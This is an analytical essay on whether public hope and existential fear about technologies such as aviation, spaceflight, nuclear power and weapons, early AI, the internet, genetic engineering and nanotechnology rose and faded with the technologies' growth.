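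A defender of the view could say that speed is the wrong measure and that people feared how much damage one bomber could do. That quantity was growing slowly in 1932 and jumped in 1945, when a single plane destroyed Hiroshima. On this measure the fear did keep pace with the growth, but it never faded. Landau-Taylor writes that after 1945 people stopped expecting some unknown future weapon to destroy civilisation and began to expect that a particular weapon would do so within their own lifetimes.

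### Spaceflight

Spaceflight inspired larger hopes than aviation and almost no existential fear of its own. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, many Americans were frightened, but mainly by the rocket, which could also deliver a hydrogen bomb to an American city, rather than the satellite itself. Spaceflight had one of the steepest growth curves of the century, so it is a counterexample to the claim that hope and fear rise together on the steep part of the curve.

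The first Moon landing, in July 1969, came less than twelve years after Sputnik. Pan Am took reservations for commercial flights to the Moon, and by Cegłowski's account its waiting list had more than 90,000 names. In September 1969 a group under Vice President Spiro Agnew gave President Nixon plans that included landing people on Mars in the 1980s. Nixon approved only the Space Shuttle. The last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1972, and nobody has walked on it since.

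NASA's share of federal spending peaked at 4.4 per cent in 1966 and fell to about 1 per cent by 1975. The most ambitious plans appeared in 1969, three years after the budget had begun to shrink, while the achievements that earlier budgets had paid for were still arriving. Anyone judging by those achievements would have seen accelerating growth, even though the budget showed a programme in decline.

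Public enthusiasm was also weaker than the waiting list suggests. The historian Roger Launius collected opinion polls from the period and found that a majority of Americans thought Apollo was worth its cost only around the time of the first landing. Once the United States had beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon, few voters wanted to pay for a mission to Mars. As with the supersonic airliner, weak support was as much a cause of the slowdown as a result of it.

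Hopes for spaceflight revived with reusable rockets. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, first landed the booster of an orbital rocket in December 2015 and first reflew one in March 2017. In September 2016, Musk presented a plan for a city of a million people on Mars. The world was then making about 85 orbital launch attempts a year, well below the roughly 140 in 1967, so the renewed hope was based on a demonstration and came before launches started growing again.

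Growth did follow. Mondaq's *U.S. Space Dominance* (2026), a law firm's summary of American policy, reports 329 commercial launches worldwide in 2025, 217 of them by the United States. The US government expects 10,000 licensed launches and re-entries a year by 2035. US launches alone would have to grow by about 47 per cent a year for ten years to reach that number.

The hopes for spaceflight in the 1960s fit the descriptive claim fairly well, since they rose with the achievements and collapsed soon after. Their return also suggests that hope is somewhat connected to growth, or at least to the prospect of it. But when a technology can start growing again after forty years, it is hard to say when its growth phase ended. A 1990 forecast that spaceflight had passed its inflection point would have been right about journeys to the Moon but wrong about launches.

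### Nuclear power

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". The country's first full-scale nuclear power station was still three years away. The Commission had been much more cautious with Congress a few months earlier, suggesting only that nuclear electricity might come to cost about the same as other kinds. Some historians think Strauss had fusion in mind, which no power station yet uses.

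The larger hopes lasted about twenty years. In the early 1970s the Commission expected the United States to have around 1,000 reactors by 2000, and it had 104. The growth phase has several possible end dates:

| Measure, worldwide | Peak |
|---|---|
| Reactors on which construction began | Mid-1970s, about 40 a year |
| Reactors newly connected to the grid | 1984 and 1985, 33 a year |
| Share of the world's electricity | 1996, about 17.5% |
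| Electricity generated | 2006, a record that stood until 2024 |

Reactors take years to build, so the number starting operation falls about a decade after orders collapse. American utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Demand for electricity had slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates had risen, and each new plant seemed to cost more than the one before. These problems preceded the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which people often blame for the industry's decline.

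Public fear of nuclear power rose after reactor orders had collapsed, at about the time when utilities were switching on new reactors fastest. In the mid-1970s clear majorities of Americans still supported building more nuclear plants. By the early 1980s, after Three Mile Island, opponents outnumbered supporters, and the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 hardened opposition in much of Europe. Fear therefore rose when growth stopped if growth is measured by orders, but the two peaked together if it is measured by new reactors entering service.

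The accidents explain when opinion changed better than either measure does. Opinion moved after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and again after Fukushima in Japan in 2011, when the world's nuclear output was hardly growing. Germany decided within months to close its remaining reactors, and shut the last three in April 2023. People mostly feared accidents and radiation, which is not existential fear, so nuclear power is mainly a test of the claim about hope.

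The case supports the view quite well as far as hope is concerned. Expectations were extravagant while orders were growing, then modest for about thirty years. The causal claim is also plausible, because investors who watched costs rise and orders disappear had good reason to stop expecting cheap electricity. But rising cost was probably the main cause of both the end of orders and the loss of hope.

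The present revival of interest in nuclear power, like the one in spaceflight, began before much new growth. At the UN climate conference of December 2023, more than twenty governments pledged to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner plans to restart. Gallup found that 44 per cent of Americans favoured nuclear power in 2016 and 61 per cent in 2025.

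About 70 reactors were under construction in 2025, around half of them in China. The two newest US reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, began operating about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. Supporters now mostly promise low emissions and reliable supply rather than electricity too cheap to meter.

### Nuclear weapons

The destructive power of a single nuclear bomb grew faster than anything else in these cases. The Hiroshima bomb of 1945 had a yield of about 15 kilotons of TNT. In October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times as powerful and still the largest ever tested. That is nearly 12 doublings in 16 years, or one every 17 months.

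Yields stopped growing partly because large bombs waste their energy. A bomb's blast spreads through a volume, so the radius R that it destroys grows only with the cube root of the yield Y, and the area grows with the square of that radius:

R ∝ Y^(1/3), so area ∝ Y^(2/3)

If an air force divides the same total yield among n bombs and spaces them out, the total area it destroys is:

n × (Y/n)^(2/3) = n^(1/3) × Y^(2/3)

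Five hundred 100-kiloton bombs release the same energy as the 50-megaton bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961, but they destroy about eight times the area. As missiles became more accurate and began to carry several warheads each, the superpowers moved to smaller bombs. The danger therefore did not necessarily stop growing when yields did.

Other measures peaked at other times. The total yield of the American arsenal peaked in 1960 at about 20,000 megatons, and the number of American warheads peaked in 1967 at about 31,000. The world total kept rising as the Soviet Union overtook the United States, and peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986.

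People first feared that nuclear explosions themselves would end civilisation. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard described "cobalt bombs" designed to spread long-lasting radioactivity, which led to widespread fear that a war would poison the whole planet. Landau-Taylor points out that nobody ever built one. The table compares some signs of public fear with the size of the world's arsenals. The polls asked different questions, so their percentages are not strictly comparable.

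| Year | Warheads worldwide | Sign of public fear |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | About 13,000 | 64% of Americans call nuclear war the country's most urgent problem |
| 1964 | About 35,000 | 16% do |
| 1982 | About 57,000 | About a million people demonstrate in New York |
| 2022 | About 12,700 | Nearly half of Americans are very concerned that Russia will target the US |

In a 1984 article, the historian Paul Boyer described the years from 1963 to 1980 as a time of apathy about nuclear weapons. Arsenals nearly tripled between 1959 and 1964, while the share of Americans who ranked nuclear war as the country's top problem fell by three-quarters. If fear had followed the level of the threat, it would have grown.

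The causal claim fits better if growth means the gain per year. The United States added more warheads in 1960 than in any other year, the largest test came in 1961, and fear fell soon afterwards. The timing matches more closely than in any of the other cases. However, the American government kept the size of its stockpile secret for decades, so slower production is unlikely to have reassured the public. People did know that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had ended without war, and that in August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Their tests then moved underground, and the fallout that had worried parents in the 1950s declined. Boyer also thought the Vietnam War had drawn activists away to another cause.

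The treaty also suggests that the causal claim may be backwards. Fear of fallout was one of the main reasons governments negotiated it, and after signing it they could no longer test a 50-megaton bomb. The largest underground test in history, in 1971, was about a tenth as powerful. Fear therefore helped to limit yields, much as Platt hoped that fear of war would lead governments to agree on controls.

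The fear returned in the early 1980s. Détente had broken down, the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and both sides were placing new missiles in Europe. In November 1983, some 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Warhead numbers were rising by only about 3 or 4 per cent a year, more slowly than in the 1960s when the public had lost interest, and the bombs were getting smaller. Worsening relations between the two governments explain why the fear came back when it did, while changes in warhead numbers and bomb size do not.

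In 1987 the superpowers agreed to destroy whole classes of missiles, and they later agreed to cut their long-range arsenals. By the start of 2025 the world had about 12,200 warheads, roughly a sixth of the peak, and the United States and Russia still owned nearly nine-tenths of them. Public fear declined when the Cold War ended, but the arsenals began to shrink at the same time, so we can't tell from the years around 1990 whether the smaller numbers or the end of the conflict reassured people.

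Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 revived fear of nuclear war within weeks, even though arsenals were smaller than at any time since the 1950s. In a 2025 YouGov survey of the United States and five European countries, between 41 and 55 per cent of people in each country expected another world war within ten years, and most thought it would involve nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. China had about 600 warheads in 2025 and was adding around 100 a year, but the world total was still far below its earlier level.

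Nuclear weapons therefore contradict the descriptive claim, since fear was low for much of the growth phase and has been high again decades after it. They also give the causal claim little support. Fear fell after treaties and crises that ended peacefully, and it rose when nuclear powers threatened one another, roughly as one would expect if people accepted the weapons' existence as a given and were judging the chance of war.

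Nuclear yields stopped rising 65 years ago and warhead numbers 40 years ago, but both had by then far exceeded the level needed to kill a hundred million people. Landau-Taylor, who doubts that a nuclear war would end civilisation, accepts that one could kill that many. A single American missile submarine can carry about 90 warheads, and even the common type has several times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

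## Computers, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as test cases

Computing and genetic engineering, unlike airliner speeds and nuclear yields, kept growing for decades after people first expected miracles or disasters from them. Nobody has built the kind of nanotechnology that people feared most. If hopes and fears faded in these fields too, slower growth can't be the only reason.

### Automation in the 1960s

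The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, warned President Lyndon Johnson in March of that year that computers were about to overturn the American economy. The committee predicted that computers and self-regulating machines would together give the country "almost unlimited productive capacity" and need less and less human labour. Because most people depended on jobs for the money to buy things, it expected a permanent class of jobless poor despite the potential abundance.

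As evidence, the committee cited growth in output per hour of work of more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, well above the historical average, while unemployment stayed at or above 5.5 per cent. It thought that over eight million people wanted work, twice the official count. Harrington (1965), in *Statues of Daedalus*, reported that a Senate subcommittee was also alarmed and had called similar trends a "manpower revolution". These fears about work were not existential. The committee did worry about the end of civilisation, but it attributed that danger to nuclear weapons.

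In February 1966, Time's *The Futurists* presented the hopeful forecast that by 2000 machines would produce so much that everyone in the United States would in effect be independently wealthy. One estimate was that only 10 per cent of the population would work, compared with 40 per cent at the time, and another was that even non-working families would have an income of $30,000 to $40,000 a year. Gizmodo's *What to do with all this leisure time?* converts the higher figure to just under $250,000 in 2007 dollars.

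In fact, about 49 per cent of Americans had jobs in 2000, and the median household earned about $42,000, or roughly $8,000 in 1966 dollars. The sceptics in the essay were also wrong when they predicted that shopping from home would flop because women liked to get out of the house.

The essay calls extrapolation the futurists' basic tool, but this forecast went far beyond it. A typical family earned about $7,500 in 1966. To multiply that income by four while the share of people at work fell from 40 to 10 per cent, each worker would have had to produce 16 times as much:

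4 × (40%/10%) = 16

Output per worker would have had to grow by about 8.5 per cent a year for 34 years. At the 3.5 per cent that had so impressed the committee, it would have little more than tripled.

Hope and fear about computers both appeared while computers were spreading very fast. Time's *This 50-Year-Old Prediction About Computers Will Make You Sad* (2015) reports that the United States had 22,500 computers in 1965, up from about 100 a little over a decade earlier. That is nearly eight doublings. Most of the alarm had gone by the end of the 1960s, although computers were still spreading and improving quickly.

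People had tied their fear to the unemployment rate, which the government published every month, and that rate fell to 3.8 per cent in 1966 and 3.5 per cent in 1969. The White House had told the committee that it was asking Congress for a commission on technological change, and in 1966 that commission blamed the earlier unemployment mainly on weak demand.

In *Postscript Re*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) looked back at the forecast and wrote that productivity had kept growing exponentially but work had not disappeared. He suggested that wealth had become more unequal, that law and habit had entrenched the work ethic, and that computers might create a good deal of work, such as staffing helpdesks. Productivity growth was less steady than he described, since it roughly halved in the United States after 1973. But that slowdown came too late to explain why the alarm had faded.

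### Earlier booms in artificial intelligence

People still hoped for thinking machines after the alarm about automation had faded. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in Life magazine, described a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could push a ramp against a platform, roll up it and nudge a block off the edge. The robot understood about 100 words of written English.

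Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Other researchers thought 15 years more likely but agreed that such a machine would come and that it could wipe out war and poverty. Some also feared that a computer able to design a better one might start a spiral that nobody could control, and Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that, with luck, the machines "might decide to keep us as pets". Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him. Even so, the article expressed both enormous hope and existential fear about intelligent machines, although the one it described could barely move a block.

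Neither the hype nor the fear about AI lasted long in public. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that AI had delivered little of what its researchers had promised, and within about two years Britain and the US Defense Department had both sharply cut their AI spending.

Money returned to AI in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Japan began a project to build "fifth-generation" computers, and the United States started the Strategic Computing Initiative. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 conference debate about whether the boom would end badly. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case, which he thought unlikely, in which five years later both national projects had failed, every start-up had closed and nobody could get money for anything connected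 with AI.

Much of it happened more or less on time. *AI winter*, a history of these setbacks, dates the collapse of the market for specialised AI computers to 1987 and the end of new AI spending by the Strategic Computing Initiative to 1988. The Japanese project quietly dropped its original goals in the 1990s. Another speaker, Roger Schank, had foreseen how this would happen. Large companies were staffing AI groups with people who had hardly any training in the subject, and he expected the companies' presidents to complain to the government when the groups produced too little.

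Mitch Waldrop, a reporter for Science, told the same meeting that the public's fears were as strong as its inflated hopes. People he had met at a seminar were afraid that computers would spy on them, take their jobs and leave them feeling like cogs in a machine. He didn't mention anyone who feared extinction, so the 1980s boom seems to have produced much hype but little existential fear.

Processors kept getting much faster during this second winter, so if growth means computing power, the AI winters contradict the claim that hope fades because growth slows. The claim fits better if growth means improvement in what AI programs could do, since expert systems became harder to maintain and improve as their lists of rules grew longer. But other branches of AI kept advancing. *Artificial Intelligence*, a report in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's on a 1994 conference, describes progress in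 speech recognition and in the automatic translation of company manuals.

### The internet boom

The internet revived the larger hopes. In February 1996 John Perry Barlow, a lyricist and internet campaigner, declared cyberspace independent of the world's governments. In July 1997 Wired, a magazine popular during the internet boom, predicted 25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment for the whole world.

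One of the more modest predictions, shared by many people, was that the internet would let workers leave large organisations and set up on their own in "electronic cottages". John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, checked this against official American figures in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). The number of self-employed people outside farming fell between 1994 and 1999, when the internet was spreading fastest. It was the first fall in any five-year period since 1960.

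The Nasdaq, a share index dominated by technology companies, peaked at 5,049 on 10 March 2000 and had fallen 78 per cent by October 2002.

| Year | Nasdaq at year-end | World population online | US adults online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2,471 | 7% | 52% |
| 2001 | 1,950 | 8% | 55% |
| 2002 | 1,336 | 11% | 59% |
| 2005 | 2,205 | 16% | 68% |

The number of internet users worldwide grew by about 60 per cent between 2000 and 2002. Growth did slow in the United States, where the share of adults online had risen by seven or eight percentage points a year in the late 1990s, about twice as fast as during the crash. This slowdown may have contributed to the loss of enthusiasm, but it was hardly large enough to explain a fall of 78 per cent.

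Investors had also believed in growth that was not happening. Telecommunications executives often said that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T, found that it was really doubling about once a year. The difference is enormous after three years:

- doubling every 100 days: 2^(1,095/100) ≈ 2,000 times the traffic
- doubling every year: 2³ = 8 times the traffic

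Companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone could use, and many went bankrupt while traffic was still roughly doubling every year. Like the forecasters of 1966, they had expected exponential growth much faster than what occurred. Their hopes collapsed when growth fell short of their expectations, which can happen even if growth never slows.

Hardly anyone saw the internet as a threat to humanity, apart from a brief worry about the Year 2000 computer problem. The crash also did little to change the more extreme hopes and fears about intelligent machines. In a talk, Vinge (2005), the mathematician and novelist who had popularised the idea of the Singularity, called it "the most likely non-catastrophic scenario on the horizon". He added that it could itself be catastrophic, especially if the transition took less than about 100 hours. He based his argument on computer hardware, which had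 kept improving while internet shares fell.

### Recombinant DNA

Time also reported in 1966 that biologists expected to change the information in DNA before the end of the century, and they did so in 1973. Some hoped that people would direct their own evolution, while others worried about unforeseen mutations and about who would be in charge.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed, using a method that many laboratories could repeat, that bacteria would copy spliced foreign DNA. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new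 toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses.

About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should replace this moratorium. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Researchers would do the riskier work in sealed laboratories, with weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and would not do the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar rules in June 1976 for all the research it funded.

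Public alarm peaked after that. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT, and a panel of residents studied the subject for months before recommending that the work go ahead. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff warned of an irreversible attack on the biosphere. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, but none became law. By October 1980 the public mood had changed so much that shares in Genentech, the company Boyer had co-founded, rose from $35 to $88 within an hour of going on sale.

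The fear came before nearly all of the growth. When Cambridge stopped the experiments, no company was yet selling a product made by this technique. The first such product, human insulin made by bacteria, went on sale in 1982.

Experience is a better explanation for why the fear went away than the protection the rules offered. Thousands of experiments had caused no known outbreak, and tests suggested that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too weak to start an epidemic. If people had stopped worrying only because of the rules, they should have started again when the NIH began to relax them at the end of the 1970s, but they did not.

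Capability kept growing long afterwards. The best continuous record of that growth is the US National Human Genome Research Institute's data on the cost of sequencing, or reading, a human genome, which start in 2001.

| Period | Cost of one human genome | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | About 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2015 | $7.1 million to $1,245 | About 8 months |
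| October 2015 to May 2022 | $1,245 to $525 | About 5 years |

The cost of sequencing DNA fell fastest about thirty years after Asilomar, when few people outside biology were afraid of genetic engineering. That cost is an imperfect measure of danger, since building a pathogen requires writing DNA as well as reading it. But writing DNA also became cheaper, falling from roughly $10 per letter around 2000 to less than ten cents in the early 2020s.

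### The return of concern about engineered pathogens

Fear of genetic engineering has since come back in a narrower form. In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's group in New York State made live poliovirus from mail-order DNA. In 2011 teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Flu researchers suspended such work for a year, and from 2014 to 2017 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS more dangerous. Early in 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000.

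The quarrel over bird flu broke out while sequencing costs were falling fastest, which could support the view. But the Dutch team finished its work by passing the virus from one ferret to another ten times, a method much older than cheap sequencing. Concern also grew after 2020, when costs were falling more slowly, because Covid-19 had shown what a pandemic could do and some people suspected that the virus came from a laboratory. Its origin is still disputed.

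In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against making "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and few predators could digest them. Nobody can make one yet, so this fear also precedes the technology. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous experiments on pathogens until they had a new policy. Landau-Taylor counts engineered pandemics among the fears that never became popular, and that still seems roughly right. The people most worried now are specialists, who have followed the growth in capability more closely than anyone else.

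### Assemblers and grey goo

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler, an engineer then at MIT, described a more complete control of matter using assemblers, molecule-sized machines that would build things by placing molecules one at a time. With the right instructions and materials, an assembler could make almost anything, including another assembler.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was an early admirer. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalls that the book calmed him. If utopia was coming anyway, he saw less reason to stay up all night solving present problems. He also lists benefits that Drexler and his co-authors later imagined, including cures for cancer and the common cold, cheap solar power, the return of extinct species and products that cost no more than wood.

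Drexler gave equal attention to the danger. Suppose an assembler needs 1,000 seconds to copy itself. Starting from one, the number after t seconds is:

N(t) = 2^(t/1000)

If assemblers copied themselves every 1,000 seconds, one would become about 69 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. Drexler calculated that they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they didn't run out of materials long before then. Joy quotes a passage warning that assemblers that could feed on living things might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People in the field called this the grey goo problem.

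The calculation assumes pure exponential growth, but it describes a machine that nobody had built or could build, so the fear was not based on any record of growth in nanotechnology. It also omits the limits that real replicators would face, such as energy, raw materials and heat, some of which the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas estimated in 2000. The faster replicators consumed the biosphere, the hotter they would run and the sooner people would detect them.

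Popular fear of grey goo probably peaked between 2000 and 2004. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of deadly nanomachines, became a bestseller in 2002, and in 2003 a Canadian campaign group demanded a moratorium on some nanotechnology research. By then Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, was arguing that assemblers were impossible because their "fingers" would be too fat to place single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers.

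In 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering saw no sign that anyone could make self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future and recommended more attention to whether tiny particles were toxic. By then, Drexler himself argued that a molecular factory wouldn't need machines able to survive outside it, so engineers could easily avoid a runaway accident. He still thought someone might build such machines on purpose.

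The fear then faded quickly, even as spending on nanotechnology grew. The US government's budget for it rose from $464 million in 2001 to $1.9 billion in 2010. Most of the money went to new materials, electronics and medicine rather than assemblers, and the word "nanotechnology" came to mean that kind of work. Some of this work succeeded. The Covid-19 vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna, for example, carry their genetic material in fatty particles about 100 nanometres wide. Assemblers made so little progress that people lost interest in both the promised utopia and the threat of grey goo.

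### Joy's warning and the reply

In his essay in the April 2000 issue of Wired, Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differed from earlier dangerous technologies because their products could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and large installations, but the new technologies might need only knowledge, so small groups or even individuals could cause destruction on a huge scale. Joy mainly feared that genetic engineering could lead to an engineered plague, nanotechnology to grey goo, and robotics to a species that would replace us.

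Joy's own change of mind is good evidence that people form such fears by extrapolating growth. He had known about the dangers of nanotechnology since the 1980s, but physicists persuaded him that it would not work soon, and he moved on. He also expected chips to stop improving in about 2010. Then, in the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made from single molecules were now practical. Joy concluded that computers could keep improving for another 30 years and be a million times as powerful by 2030. He reread Drexler and was dismayed by how little he had remembered of the warnings.

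He considered defences against runaway replicators but rejected them, because an artificial immune system for the biosphere might attack the biosphere itself. He proposed relinquishment instead, which meant giving up the most dangerous lines of research. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, though he admitted that checking compliance would be much harder for technologies with so many commercial uses.

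Brown and Duguid (2000) replied to Joy in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* on 13 April, the day before the Nasdaq fell by nearly 10 per cent. They thought it significant that his warning had appeared in Wired, which had cheered on digital technology for most of a decade. In the longer version of their reply, they compared Wired's circle to investors who had gone straight from euphoria to gloom. Joy wrote his essay during the boom, so his dread can't have been a reaction to the crash. This timing supports the idea that hype and existential fear flourish together.

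Brown and Duguid thought hype and fear came from the same error, which they called tunnel vision. Forecasters look at a technology in isolation and count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as though every step after the first were easy. They cited R. M. Langer, a physicist who predicted in 1940 that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power cars and that cheap atomic energy would abolish classes and nations. Langer admitted that nobody had yet worked out any of this, but he considered the remaining difficulties matters of detail.

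Brown and Duguid argued that such forecasts leave out society. A year or two earlier, genetically modified crops had seemed unstoppable. Then European regulators, Indian farmers and consumers resisted, and the maker of StarLink maize, which had earned less than $1 million from licensing it, faced costs of hundreds of millions after the maize turned up in food. Replicators also depend on their surroundings. A virus that kills too efficiently destroys its hosts, and people can organise to change the conditions in which it spreads. Brown and Duguid still saw some use in Joy's warning, because a society that hears a prophecy of doom can act to prevent it.

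Joy's dates for nanotechnology have proved wrong in the 26 years since. He thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was quite likely by 2020, but it has not happened. He also expected molecular electronics to become enormously lucrative by 2010, and it did not. In 2002, Bell Labs found that Jan Hendrik Schön, who worked in the field, had fabricated many of his results, in one of the worst frauds in modern physics.

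Joy's forecast of a million-fold increase in computing power over 30 years has held up much better. It implies a doubling every 18 months, or about a 100,000-fold increase by 2025. A fast personal computer in 2000 could do about 4 billion calculations a second at best, while the fastest graphics card for home computers in 2025 does about 100 trillion, or 25,000 times as many. That is within a factor of four of the forecast, although silicon rather than single molecules made it possible.

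Brown and Duguid were right that useful nanomachines of Drexler's kind were "probably decades away". They were less successful with computers. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the learning ability, common sense or language of a five-year-old. This was fair in 2000, but chatbots since 2022 have made at least the part about language obsolete. Brown and Duguid had concluded from the lack of such a machine that artificial life would long remain a metaphor for society and not a threat to it. They also reported that robotics experts at a conference in 2000, asked to rate from zero to five the possibility that robots would eventually displace humans, had settled on zero.

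Their argument about society has a mixed record too. They quoted a supporter of food biotech who declared it dead. Opposition kept genetically modified crops out of most European fields, but the area planted worldwide grew from about 44 million hectares in 2000 to more than 200 million in 2023. Nobody knew how to make assemblers, so social resistance had little to do with their absence.

Engineered pathogens are the best test of the disagreement, but they have not yet settled it. No engineered pathogen is known to have caused an epidemic. Many companies that sell DNA check orders for dangerous sequences, and governments have paused some experiments, much as Brown and Duguid would have expected. But most of these checks are voluntary, and knowledge of how to engineer pathogens has spread as widely as Joy feared. Scientists who want nobody to make mirror bacteria are asking for almost exactly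 what Joy meant by relinquishment.

### Which cases fit

| Case | Hope and fear compared with growth |
|---|---|
| Automation in the 1960s | Both rose during rapid growth and faded while it continued |
| Early AI | Hope collapsed twice when programs disappointed, although hardware kept improving |
| The internet | Hope collapsed as American growth slowed and world growth continued; little existential fear |
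| Recombinant DNA | Fear came before most of the growth and faded during it |
| Engineered pathogens | Fear returned after particular experiments and the pandemic |
| Grey goo | Fear rose and faded without any growth in assemblers |

The AI winters and the dotcom crash fit the view best, but only for hope. Even then, people gave up when results fell short of their expectations, which is different from growth slowing down. Worry about automation faded while the technology was still growing, and so did fear of recombinant DNA, which some scientists had considered a threat to all life.

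Fears of escaped bacteria and grey goo reasonably came early, because a single escape could be enough to cause disaster even if the replicator were still expensive and rare. Such a fear should begin when people believe that somebody could soon make the replicator, and it should fade if they learn that nobody can or that it would do no harm.

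## Whether a fear that faded was mistaken

People stopped fearing escaped bacteria after years of experiments caused no outbreak, but they lost interest in nuclear war in the 1960s while arsenals were still growing. Those who infer that a present existential fear is probably mistaken because earlier ones faded treat these cases alike.

### Ceilings and danger levels

A plateau prevents a danger only if growth stops below the level at which the technology becomes dangerous. Suppose that a technology's ceiling is equally likely to be any whole number of doublings from 1 to 10 above today's level, and that the technology becomes dangerous at 4 doublings. Growth stops short of the danger only if the ceiling is 1, 2 or 3 doublings, which has a 30 per cent chance. In the other 70 per cent of cases, growth reaches the dangerous level before it stops, so even someone who is certain that the curve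 is a sigmoid should expect the danger to arrive.

The answer depends as much on the danger level as on the ceiling. If the danger began at 8 doublings, growth would stop short of it 70 per cent of the time. If the danger level, like the ceiling, were equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, the chance would be 45 per cent, because the ceiling is the lower number in 45 of the 100 possible pairs. With the danger level at 4, the chance drops from 30 to 12.5 per cent if the technology has doubled twice and is still growing, because the ceiling must then be between 3 and 10, and only one of those eight values is below 4.

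Astral Codex Ten, writing about AI, puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims a trend will never reach some frightening level, and asks what model they are using. That seems fair, but people who predict the danger should also have to say roughly at what level it begins and why.

The ceiling also has to apply to the quantity that makes the technology dangerous. If the danger comes from the number of owners, it could keep increasing for decades after performance levels off, because falling prices would let more people afford the technology.

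### What fading says about a danger

If fears faded only when people learned that they were wrong, fading would be excellent evidence. But people also get tired of a subject or find something newer to worry about. Suppose that a danger has a 20 per cent chance of being real, and that public fear would fade within a few decades in 60 per cent of cases where the danger is real and 90 per cent of cases where it is not. The probability that the danger is real, once the fear has faded, is:

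(0.2 × 0.6)/(0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.12/0.84 ≈ 14%

Out of 100 such dangers, 20 are real and 80 are not. People forget 12 of the real ones and 72 of the others, so 12 of the 84 forgotten dangers are real.

These numbers are only illustrative, but the result depends mainly on the ratio of 60 to 90. If fear faded equally often whether or not the danger was real, the probability would stay at 20 per cent. For it to fall below 5 per cent, fear would have to fade in fewer than about 19 per cent of the cases where the danger was real. That seems unlikely, given how quickly Americans lost interest in nuclear war.

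It is therefore better to look at why people changed their minds. The experiments with recombinant DNA were good evidence that ordinary laboratory bacteria would not start an epidemic. Someone who knows about those experiments learns almost nothing more from the public calming down.

### The ozone layer

A fear can also fade because people removed the danger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and harms crops. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains that CFCs circulate near the ground for decades without reacting. When they drift high enough, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone repeatedly.

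In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning each spring. Before 1979, nobody had recorded less than 220 Dobson units, the standard unit for the amount of ozone overhead. According to NASA, the yearly minimum was 194 in 1979, 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994.

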